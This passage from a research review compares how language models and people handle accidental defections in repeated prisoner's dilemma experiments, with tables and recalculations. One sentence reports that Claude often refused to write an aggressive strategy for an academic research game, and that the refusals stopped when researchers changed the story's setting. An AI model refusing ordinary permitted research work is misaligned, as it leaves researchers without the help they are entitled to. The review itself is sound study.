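Subjects in both of the larger experiments knew the error rate. In many real dealings, people see only their own outcomes and have to work out what the other person did. Evans and Sesmero (2022) studied this in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* with 80 subjects at Purdue University, 36 of whom played with noise. Mutual cooperation gave each player 48 points and mutual defection gave each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 13. In the noisy version, the computer added a random number between −24 and 24 to each player's points, and players never saw each other's moves.

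A cooperator who receives between 24 and 37 points can't tell whether the partner cooperated and luck was bad, or the partner defected and luck was good. If both players cooperate, this happens in about 29% of rounds. Players also received a weak clue, whether the partner's points were above or below a number they had chosen before the game.

Subjects cooperated in 40% of rounds with noise and 68% without. The rates were similar in the first round of the first game, at 61% with noise and 57% without, but by the last three games they were 37% and 68%. Evans and Sesmero also paid subjects for accurate guesses about the partner's move. Subjects guessed wrong 33% of the time in the ambiguous range, and still guessed wrong about 8% of the time outside it, where they could identify the move from their own points.

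Noise did not make these subjects more forgiving of defection. The paper treats its figures for responses to a partner's move as response rates, but they are shares of all rounds. Once converted to response rates, they show that subjects cooperated 15% of the time with noise and 14% without after a move they believed was a defection. After a move they believed was cooperative, they cooperated 64% of the time with noise and 91% without. In the last three games, 15% of subjects with noise played tit-for-tat, compared with 54% of those without, and 38% of subjects with noise always defected.

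Evans and Sesmero suggest that noise weakens the threat of punishment, since a player can hope to defect unnoticed and fears that the partner will do the same. Not telling subjects the error rate may also have contributed, because they had to estimate how often chance would hide a defection. With only three noisy sessions, the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Agreeing on a punishment

People can also talk, and an apology may persuade the injured player to skip the punishment. If defectors can always count on being forgiven, the threat of punishment no longer deters them. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) work out punishments that players would still carry out after such talks.

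With perfect monitoring, a player who defects is punished in the next round by having to cooperate while the injured player defects. At the standard payoffs, the injured player earns 5 points in that round instead of 3, and so has no reason to skip the punishment. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so players have no incentive to defect if δ is at least 2/3. The defector also does better by accepting the punishment, because defecting again gains only 1 point and delays the punishment by a round.

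With noisy public signals, one round of punishment can be too weak because the punished player may defect and still produce a good signal by luck. At the payoffs in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, the agreement holds only with an additional round in which both players defect. With private signals, the punishment depends on what each player reports seeing. Players would report defections they had not seen if they earned more by punishing than by cooperating, and would hide real ones if they earned less, so truthful reporting requires that the injured player earn exactly the same either way.

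### What a fair comparison with a language model needs

A model and the people it is compared with have to face the same error rate, since people's leniency at the ratio of 4 went from 42% to 77% to 66% as the rate rose from 0 to 1/16 to 1/8. The errors also have to be of the same kind. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) consider public signals that always match when both players make the same move and vary independently otherwise. Players then know that their moves differed if the signals differ, and they can cooperate until then, however often the signals are wrong. The payoffs and the chance of another round should match as well.

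The instructions about errors matter just as much. Many of the Harvard subjects said they had cooperated after a first defection because they assumed it was an error. A model whose prompt never mentions errors lacks that reason to cooperate. To reproduce that experiment, the prompt would have to state the error rate, mark which of the model's own moves the computer had reversed, and leave the partner's reversals unmarked.

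Comparing models with people also requires the same analysis, including the same situations that count as leniency and the same list of candidate strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues did not include the running-score strategy among their 20, so their method would have assigned anyone who used it to some other strategy. Even when the percentages agree, the estimated shares of each strategy describe differences between people, while fifty answers from one model show how much a single player varies.

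The human figures in the first table come from people who had already played several games and seen how they turned out, whereas a model instance is playing its first game unless its prompt includes earlier ones.

Of the model studies described so far, those by Fontana and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues did not introduce errors, so they do not meet the conditions on error rate and instructions. The right human benchmark for their results is play without errors, either the 42% leniency in the no-error group or the perfect-monitoring column of memory-one frequencies, with allowance for different payoffs. A model that responded to defection exactly as people do without errors would look harsh compared with the 63–77% leniency in noisy games. Pal and colleagues also estimated strategies from hypothetical situations rather than whole games.

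Strategies that a model writes as code can meet the condition on error rate exactly. They also produce records of whole games, which researchers can analyse with the same method as human play. Whether they meet the condition on instructions depends on whether the prompt told the model, before it wrote the strategy, that moves would misfire.

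## Strategies written by language models and run with random errors

Fudenberg and colleagues had a computer reverse people's moves at random. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did the same to the moves of strategies that language models had written in advance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, described the strategies in ordinary language, and GPT-4o turned all of them into Python functions. These played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the noisy matches, the program flipped each player's move independently with a probability of 10%, an execution error rate of ε = 0.1.

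The models wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) under each of three prompts. The default prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy. The self-critique prompt asks the model to list the weaknesses of its default strategy and rewrite it. The story prompt describes a situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without using game theory terms. The model plans for that situation first and then adapts the plan to the game. One of the original stories was about academics who could share findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped.

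The paper does not say whether the prompts warned the models about random errors in their moves, which matters because many of the Harvard subjects were lenient because they knew about the errors. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the protocol with other models and counted 1,800 strategies, twice the number needed for a single set, because it included both "clean" and "noise-aware" variants. If the original study also had two sets, some of the difference between its noisy and error-free games comes from the models writing different strategies. Willis and colleagues released their prompts, strategies and code, so readers can check whether it did. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), the short conference version, covers only GPT-4o and has no noisy games.

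### What the errors cost

The table gives the average points per round when two cooperative strategies written by the same model play each other. The last column is calculated from those averages, as explained below.

| Model and prompt | No errors | 10% errors | Rounds of mutual defection with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 6–15% |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 2.99 | 2.61 | 6–15% |
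| GPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 | 4–9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 2.07 | 31–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 2.86 | 2.05 | 32–43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 | 7–20% |

Without errors, the two models' default strategies look the same. Most strategies in both sets open with cooperation and then play something close to tit-for-tat, and a pair that never defects earns 3 points whether or not it would have forgiven a defection. With errors, even two unconditional cooperators earn only 2.89, so 0.11 of each loss below is unavoidable. GPT-4o's default strategies lose 0.38 and do as well as two win-stay, lose-shift players, who earn 2.60. Its story strategies match generous tit-for-tat at 2.74. Claude's default strategies lose 0.92 and do worse than plain tit-for-tat, which earns 2.25.

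Some of Claude's cooperative strategies must therefore keep punishing a defection for longer than tit-for-tat does. One possible cause is that Claude's strategies, unlike GPT-4o's, often compare their own running total with the opponent's. Random errors alone push those totals apart. If both players always intend to cooperate, the gap after 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 67 points, so a strategy that punishes whenever it is well behind would be punishing its opponent for random errors. The paper does not test this explanation.

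Willis and colleagues infer from Claude's scores of around 2 that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection, but a score of 2.07 means that at most 42% did. Their estimate would be right if the two players always made the same move, since 2 is halfway between the 3 points for mutual cooperation and the 1 point for mutual defection. But even if both players intend the same move in every round, errors change exactly one move in 18% of rounds, and those rounds are worth an average of 2.5 points per player. If mutual defection did reach 42%, both players *intended* to defect in about 51% of rounds, so their estimate is roughly right as a statement about intentions. The lowest share of mutual defection consistent with this score is 31%, which occurs if the two players never both intend to cooperate. Two tit-for-tat players both defect in 25% of rounds.

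The story prompt made both models' strategies more tolerant. Willis and colleagues suggest that a real-world setting helps Claude recognise that an opponent's defection may be an accident. They also point out that the three attitudes became hard to tell apart, which they read as a sign that the model has trouble with intentions. The payoffs are consistent with both readings. With errors, Claude's cooperative story strategies earn 2.51 against each other, but its aggressive ones earn 2.19, up from 1.64 without errors. Errors can help a pair of aggressive strategies because two tit-for-tat players who both open with a defection earn 1 point a round until an error makes one of them cooperate, and from then on they average 2.25.

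### The Moran process

Head-to-head scores don't show which attitude would spread if successful players attracted imitators. To study this, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a model that Patrick Moran published in 1958 for genetics. It works as follows:

1. Start with 12 players, each with one attitude. The equal start has four of each. The aggressive start has eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral.
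2. Every player plays a 1,000-round match against each of the other 11. For each match, a player draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random. Its fitness is the total number of points it earns.
3. Choose one player to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness, and one player to remove, with the same probability for everyone. The copy takes the removed player's place.
4. Repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

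An attitude that dies out can't return, so every run ends with only one attitude left. If all attitudes earned the same payoff, each would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. The baseline for aggression is therefore 33% in the equal start and 67% in the aggressive start.

The head-to-head payoffs determine how likely each type of strategy is to be copied first. When Claude's self-critique strategies start in equal numbers and play without errors, an aggressive player averages 2.04 points a round across its 11 matches, a cooperative one 2.51 and a neutral one 2.39. The first strategy copied is therefore aggressive with a probability of 29%, compared with 33% if all three types scored equally, and this disadvantage recurs at each step. With errors, the averages are 2.03, 2.06 and 2.12, and the probability is almost exactly 33%.

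Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times for each condition. The next table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players. Its figures for Claude's story strategies come from the reprint in Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Model and prompt | Equal start, no errors | Equal start, errors | Aggressive start, no errors | Aggressive start, errors |
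|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, story | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

Errors raised the share in 11 of the 12 comparisons. With 100 runs per cell, only five of the 12 changes were larger than twice their sampling error, one of them barely. The largest rises were from 35% to 60% for GPT-4o's story strategies and from 16% to 37% for Claude's self-critique strategies.

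The exception is GPT-4o's default prompt with an aggressive majority, where the share fell from 66% to 59%. The fall is within sampling error, and the three outcomes in the error-free cell add up to 102%, so at least one of them is slightly off. But the payoffs do give reason to expect a fall. Without errors, an aggressive strategy was the best reply to another aggressive strategy, earning 1.81 against it, while a cooperative one earned 1.55. With errors, the cooperative strategy earned more, 1.69 to the aggressive one's 1.52, so an aggressive majority was no longer protected against cooperative strategies.

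### Does noise hide aggression?

Willis and colleagues suggest that aggressive strategies gain from noise because it makes their intent harder to detect. In an error-free game, an opponent who breaks a run of mutual cooperation is surely trying to exploit the other player. With errors, the same move could be an accident, so there is less reason to retaliate, and a moderately aggressive strategy can exploit others more without being punished.

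If this is what happened, aggressive strategies should exploit cooperative ones more often in the noisy matches. Two players' scores differ only in rounds where one defects and the other cooperates, and then by 5 points, so dividing the difference between their average scores by 5 gives the net share of rounds in which one exploits the other. For GPT-4o's story strategies, the aggressive side's lead over cooperative opponents grew from 0.21 to 0.44 points a round, or from about 4% of rounds to 9%, which fits the explanation. For GPT-4o's self-critique strategies, the lead grew from 0.04 to 0.10. In the other four cases it stayed about the same or shrank. For Claude's self-critique strategies, it fell from 0.08 to 0.04 even though aggressive takeovers more than doubled.

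With those strategies, errors hurt the cooperative players. In the Moran example, aggressive players earned the same with errors as without, while cooperative players lost nearly half a point because they began punishing one another by mistake. Players therefore lost less by choosing aggression, and the payoffs of the different attitudes were so close that chance decided most runs. This is why aggression took over more often with errors, even though it was never the better choice. In the noisy games, an aggressive strategy never did better than a cooperative or neutral one against any type of opponent, for either model or any prompt (one comparison, for Claude's story prompt, was a tie).

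For GPT-4o's story strategies, errors also narrowed the gap between cooperative and aggressive players by raising the aggressive players' scores. With an aggressive majority, aggressive players averaged 1.89 points at the start without errors and 2.13 with them, mostly because they did better against one another. Cooperative players stayed near 2.3.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar applied the protocol to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then, in *Not a Monolith*, to four Chinese models. Both papers used 500 runs per condition, which reduces the sampling error to about two percentage points. The table gives the share of runs that ended all-aggressive, averaged over the three prompts.

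| Model | Equal start, no errors | Equal start, errors | Aggressive start, no errors | Aggressive start, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% | 50% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% | 48% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% | 32% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13% | 40% | 43% | 74% |
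| Qwen3-Max | 9% | 35% | 33% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11% | 28% | 37% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17% | 37% | 57% | 73% |

Errors raised the aggressive share in all 48 comparisons for the eight newer models. Without errors, aggressive strategies took over far less often than their starting share would predict. With errors, most averages were near 33% or 67%, so cooperative strategies mostly lost their advantage.

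In a few cases, aggression took over more often than chance would predict. With the default prompt and an equal start, adding errors raised the share of all-aggressive runs from 1% to 44% for Qwen3-Max and from 9% to 42% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Equal payoffs can't explain 44%. The cooperative strategies may have become forgiving enough for defectors to exploit, as a constant defector exploits win-stay, lose-shift at this error rate. The idea that noise hides aggression may therefore fit some of the newer models better than it fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Not a Monolith* gives head-to-head payoffs only for games without errors, so the test used above for the older models isn't possible here.

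Zúñiga Bolívar asked whether newer models withstand noise better, and measured this by the fall in the share of runs that end all-cooperative. The share fell by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that the paper does not treat as statistically established. The share also falls when runs end all-neutral instead, even though cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically. The rise in all-aggressive runs is therefore a better guide. It was 17 points for the newer Claude and 12 for the older, which suggests that the newer model withstood noise less well.

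*Not a Monolith* also tries to separate a model's strategy from its coding skill, by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate all four Chinese models' strategies into Python. In the original study, Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o code every strategy, including Claude's, for the same reason. Zúñiga Bolívar wrongly describes that study as having each company's model code its own strategies, and presents the single coder as a correction. The study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Gemini models is the one that used a separate coder for each company.

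The coder matters because ordinary language leaves details open. If a strategy is described as forgiving an occasional defection, the coder has to settle whether that means one in three or one in twenty. Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model, DeepSeek V4, recode eight of the 75 strategies in each set, and the all-aggressive share changed by at most 4 percentage points. But the check covered only games without errors, where code for handling an unexpected defection by a cooperative partner hardly ever runs.

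A written strategy can't adjust during a game, but a model playing live might be more erratic than its own written plan. One practical advantage of written strategies, which Willis and colleagues stress, is that a user can inspect and test them before letting them act. Testing them with a few per cent of moves flipped would take little compute, and it would have exposed weaknesses in Claude's default strategies, which look flawless when no moves are flipped.

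All three studies also tested only one kind of error. Each move was flipped with a probability of 10%, and the error was public, meaning that both functions received the move actually played. The strategies were not tested on errors in which one player misreads the other's move, which can defeat rules that hold up under public errors, such as contrite tit-for-tat. The results from populations of 12 also do not establish what happens in larger ones, although the same group has since scaled its approach up to hundreds of agents.

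### Inferred strategies and an evolutionary baseline

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, by Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), the models chose each move live. No moves misfired, and errors appeared only in the theory used for comparison. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 games of ten rounds, in five languages, and knew when the game would end. The prompts gave each player a cooperative or a selfish personality. Outcomes were penalties to minimise: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the cooperator. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 to vary the stakes.

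Huynh and colleagues inferred strategies from the moves using a neural network trained on 10,000 artificial games, in which the player followed always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, with errors in either 0% or 5% of moves. They combined the network with explicit rules for clear-cut cases and kept the 81% of players whom the method could label with at least 90% confidence.

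The baseline is a calculation for a population of 100 players who use the same four strategies over ten rounds, with random errors in 5% of moves. From time to time, a player compares earnings with another player and is more likely to copy that player's strategy if the other player earns more. New strategies appear so rarely that nearly everyone uses the same one most of the time. A strategy's predicted share is the fraction of time that nearly everyone uses it.

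As the stakes increased from 0.1 to 10, the predicted share of always defect rose from about 38% to 97%. But the share inferred from the models fell from about 39% to 18%, while always cooperate and win-stay, lose-shift became more common. GPT-4o's share of always defect fell from about 49% to 21%, while Mistral Large's hardly changed.

The contrast is less striking than it looks, because raising the stakes in the baseline is not the same as raising them for an individual player. In the baseline, the chance of copying another player depends on the difference in earnings multiplied by a fixed sensitivity, so making every payoff ten times larger has the same effect as making the players ten times more sensitive. The calculation therefore predicts what happens when selection gets stronger, not that an individual will defect more when more is at stake. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number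 leaves the best reply to any strategy unchanged, so a player who cares only about expected points would behave the same way. The models' behaviour did change, and this is the more secure finding. Huynh and colleagues attribute the cooperative shift to alignment training, patterns in human-written text and the wording of the prompt, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

The shift was also limited in 30-round games with three smaller models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B), in which Huynh and colleagues varied the multiplier from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation was highest when the multiplier was 1 or 10. Qwen3's share of constant defectors was 42.5% at 0.1 and still 26–29% at 100 and 1,000.

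Errors made little difference to the baseline at high stakes, where always defect prevailed at every error rate. At the lowest stakes, raising the error rate from 0 to 30% cut the share of tit-for-tat from about 34% to 24%, while win-stay, lose-shift stayed between 22% and 26%. Huynh and colleagues count it as a point of agreement that win-stay, lose-shift was also more common than tit-for-tat among their three larger models at the two higher stakes. But those models never faced random errors, so how often they used each strategy is no evidence of how they would cope with errors. The strategy labels are also uncertain, because about a quarter of the confidently labelled players fitted more than one strategy. This can happen when a player never meets a defection, since always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift then produce the same behaviour.

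## How models react to a single defection

Random flips show how a written strategy copes with errors, but the model that wrote it never sees the defection. In the experiments below, a model sees the other player defect and then chooses a move. None of these experiments added random errors to the moves, so any conclusion about noisy play is an inference.

### Five models and one past round

Pal and colleagues showed five models a single past round and asked for the next move, 50 times per situation. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers. CD means the model cooperated and the other player defected.

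| Model | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

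Four of the five models always defected after a round in which they cooperated and the other player defected. People are more lenient, cooperating about 42% of the time after a first defection, even in games where moves are always carried out as intended. The models differed mostly in what they did later. After mutual defection, Claude and GPT-5 always went back to cooperating, and GPT-4o never did.

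The four models' lack of leniency held across 15 neutral versions of the experiment, in which Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs or the stated chance that the game would end, or added the instruction "Play like a pro". Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected after CD 750 times out of 750. Llama was less predictable. When Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating in nine steps, Llama cooperated after CD between 5 and 43 times out of 50, with no steady trend.

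The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, so repeating a prompt 50 times mostly repeated the same answer and added little evidence. Even if the answers were independent, a count of 0 out of 50 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Pal and colleagues also calculated whether each strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against itself. All five are equilibria if the game never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's still are if the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, fails in that case because it cooperates again after each round of mutual defection, so a constant defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on against it. That averages 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so the defector can expect to earn more if the game might end.

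### The same answers with misfires added

We used the Markov-chain method applied earlier to simple strategies to calculate what these answers would lead to if moves misfired. We treated each row of the table as a memory-one strategy, had two copies play each other, and flipped each intended move with probability ε. The last column gives the average number of rounds, counting the misfire itself, before both players cooperate again.

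| Model | Cooperative moves, no errors | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | Rounds until mutual cooperation returns, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 96% | 74% | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 96% | 77% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 87% | 51% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 75% | 70% | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.5% | 14% | 10,000 |

The prompts did not mention errors, so the table shows how an unadapted strategy would fare.

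GPT-5 and Claude gave the same answers in every situation except one, yet GPT-5 recovers about 16 times faster. Suppose player A defects by mistake while player B cooperates, an outcome written DC from A's side. In the next round, B defects in return. If A is Claude, it always cooperates after DC, which is kinder but starts the same cycle of alternating retaliation as tit-for-tat. GPT-5 cooperates only 54% of the time. When it defects instead, both players have defected, and both cooperate in the following round. Each round of alternating retaliation therefore has a 46% chance of leading straight back to cooperation.

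These are long-run averages, and a short game could end before any misfire. The GPT-4o figure also depends heavily on cooperation rates measured as zero. If GPT-4o actually cooperated 7% of the time after mutual defection, the highest rate consistent with the data, its long-run cooperation rate would be about 26% instead of 1.5%.

Without errors, the ranking is different. Pal and colleagues had the five inferred strategies play one another in 15 tournaments, one for each neutral version of the experiment, and Claude's won 12. Claude's quick return to cooperation earned points in those games, and no error could start a cycle of retaliation.

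### Two past rounds instead of one

Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt. This separates leniency from forgiveness more cleanly, because the prompt can show either a first defection after mutual cooperation or a model that has already retaliated. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of 50 answers that were cooperative. The last column is again this report's own calculation, which follows two copies of the same model after a single misfire, with no further errors.

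| Model | CC, then CD | CD, then DC | CD, then DD | Two copies after one misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | A cycle in which each cooperates every fourth round |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 6 | 0 | Mutual defection |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | Mutual defection |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 50 | 32 | Cooperation returns after about six rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 100 | 100 | Cooperation returns after one or two rounds |

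Llama's leniency rose from 26% with one past round in the prompt to 76% with two. A first defection looks more like a lapse when the prompt also shows earlier cooperation. But when Pal and colleagues described to Llama a second round that followed a CD first round, it cooperated only 6% of the time. The 76% rate is as high as those Fudenberg and colleagues found among people who knew that errors could change moves, although Llama's prompt did not mention errors.

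Gemini and Claude do worse with two rounds of history than with one. With one round, Gemini recovers from an error because it cooperates 42% of the time after mutual defection. With two rounds, it cooperates after mutual defection only if both players cooperated in the round before, and an error almost never produces that sequence. A single error therefore leaves two copies of Gemini defecting.

When two copies of Claude play each other and A defects by mistake, both defect in the next round. A then cooperates, but B, which A exploited two rounds earlier, defects. Both defect again, and then the roles reverse, with B cooperating and A defecting. Further errors sometimes break this cycle. If errors are rare, the two cooperate in about half of their moves over the long run, no better than tit-for-tat. Claude also defects after a round of mutual cooperation if the other player exploited it in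 the round before that, so it can end cooperation that has just begun.

The published template for these prompts gives both players the same number of points for the latest round, which is wrong whenever only one of them defected. This may be a misprint in the paper, but if the experiment used that wording, the models saw contradictory information in the cases discussed here.

### One more sentence in the prompt

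Small changes in wording can reverse a model's place in the ranking. Pal and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the interaction ends with a given probability after each round. With that probability at 1%, Llama defected after CD, DC and DD, which is memory-one Grim. Its long-run cooperation at ε = 0.01 would fall from 96% to 1.5%. GPT-4o instead began to cooperate after mutual defection, but the paper's tables give inconsistent rates for this, 34% in the raw counts and 82% in the estimated strategies. Its long-run cooperation would be 83% or 96%, depending on the rate used, up from 1.5% with the original prompt.

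The researchers also added single sentences meant to make the models more competitive or more altruistic. The table shows how often each model then cooperated after CD.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 100% | 4% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 0% | 80% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
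| "Think about fair outcomes." | 0% | 96% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| "Be a saint." | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No wording made all five models lenient, and some wordings made one model lenient without changing another. Asking Llama to be kind with the prompt "Be a saint" made it less lenient. It cooperated almost always after DC and DD but never after CD, a pattern close to Forgiver. Two copies of Llama with this prompt would cooperate in about 82% of moves at ε = 0.01, compared with 96% without it. A developer who tested only whether the model started by cooperating, or maintained cooperation, would see no difference.

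Adding competitive sentences to the prompt removed the little leniency there was. With "Maximize your own number of points" added, Claude always defected, even after mutual cooperation. The original prompt had already said that the final reward was the total number of points, so the sentence added almost no information about the game.

### Betrayal in live tournaments

In live play, the history a model sees includes its own earlier moves. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments that mixed language models with programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat, Grim and random play. For each move, the model received the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and up to 20 earlier moves. It wrote a short rationale followed by C (cooperate) or D (defect). The tournaments produced 31,949 such decisions.

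Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase gained copies in the next. Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Four used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last added Claude 3 Haiku. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and most are smaller than the ones that Pal and colleagues tested.

The table shows how often the newer models cooperated right after a round in which they had cooperated and the other player had defected.

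| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending after each round | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 25% chance | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 75% chance | 16.7% | 0% | – |
| 10% chance, with a random player put back in every phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| 10% chance, all three models with a random and a Bayesian player | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

The Bayesian player is a program that guesses which of four simple strategies its opponent uses and plays the best reply. GPT-4o mini's 16.7% appears to be one case in six, since the model made only 194 decisions in that tournament and retaliated five times.

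Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the differences as "strategic fingerprints" of the three companies, describing Gemini as ruthless and adaptive, OpenAI's models as too ready to cooperate, and Claude as the most forgiving. Gemini adapted to the length of the game. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and ended with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and died out by the third phase.

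There is weaker evidence that models from the same company forgive alike. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 62.6% of rounds after a betrayal in one study, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did in the neutral versions of Pal and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o mini was likewise more forgiving than GPT-4o. The two studies also differed in the history they showed the models and in whether the models wrote out their reasons, so the differences in forgiveness could come from the models or the methods.

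The percentages also mix different situations. A first defection after ten cooperative rounds counts the same as the fifth defection by a random player. Pal and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call the figures cumulative statistics, not strategies. The problem matters most in the last row of the table, where GPT-4o mini may have become more lenient or may have met more opponents whose defections were isolated lapses. Twelve of the 20 starting players in that tournament were language models, which almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation.

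If the rates from that tournament are nevertheless treated as memory-one strategies, the same calculation at ε = 0.01 gives 93% cooperation for two copies of Claude 3 Haiku, 82% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Leniency helps a strategy recover from a defection when it plays a copy of itself. It didn't hurt Claude much in the mixed population, where Claude grew from four places to five, while Gemini grew to six and GPT-4o mini fell to three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so differences of one or two places could be chance.

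Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the random player as a source of noise, but every move in their games was carried out as chosen. A random player defects on purpose half the time, and leniency towards it only gives it points. When they put a random player back into every phase, both models became more lenient, which would be a good response to accidental defections but a poor one to a random player.

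The models' written rationales may help explain when they retaliate. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models label a sample of these rationales. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated in 76.2% of the cases where the rationale discussed the opponent's likely strategy, and in none of the roughly 23 cases where it did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning drives the decision. But the link could come partly from the labelling, because a rationale for retaliating almost has to mention what the opponent did, and one of the two labelling models counted any reference to the opponent's past moves as discussing its strategy.

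At least one act of apparent forgiveness was a mistake. An OpenAI model cooperated right after the random player defected, but its rationale stated that both players had cooperated throughout. Statistics based only on moves count this as leniency.

### The tournament with 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had language models play against 240 programmed strategies in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They conclude that the models play as well as the best classical strategies and are nice, generous and quick to respond to provocation.

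Their definitions are simple:

- forgivingness = defections that the player answers with cooperation in the next round ÷ all defections by the opponent
- retaliation = defections that the player answers with defection in the next round ÷ all defections by the opponent

Every answered defection is either forgiven or retaliated against, so the two shares should add up to about 100%. In the paper's table, they add up to 81% for a random player and 36% for one of the classical strategies. The table also lists suspicious tit-for-tat as 100% forgiving, even though that strategy copies the opponent's last move. The table has no row for any language model, and the paper never names the models tested.

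Other results in the study also conflict. According to the abstract, the models adapt to a change in the opponent's strategy at least as fast as people, but according to the list of contributions, they are worse at this than people. The comparison is based on ten human participants. The models reportedly earned 4.25 points a round against fixed opponents while cooperating in 81% of rounds, but with the stated payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can earn at most about 3.4. Despite its large tournament, the study therefore adds little evidence about how models respond to defection.

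### Unforgiving GPT-4 and forgiving Llama 2

Earlier experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether models forgive a defection. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result held when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, or replaced points with dollars or coins.

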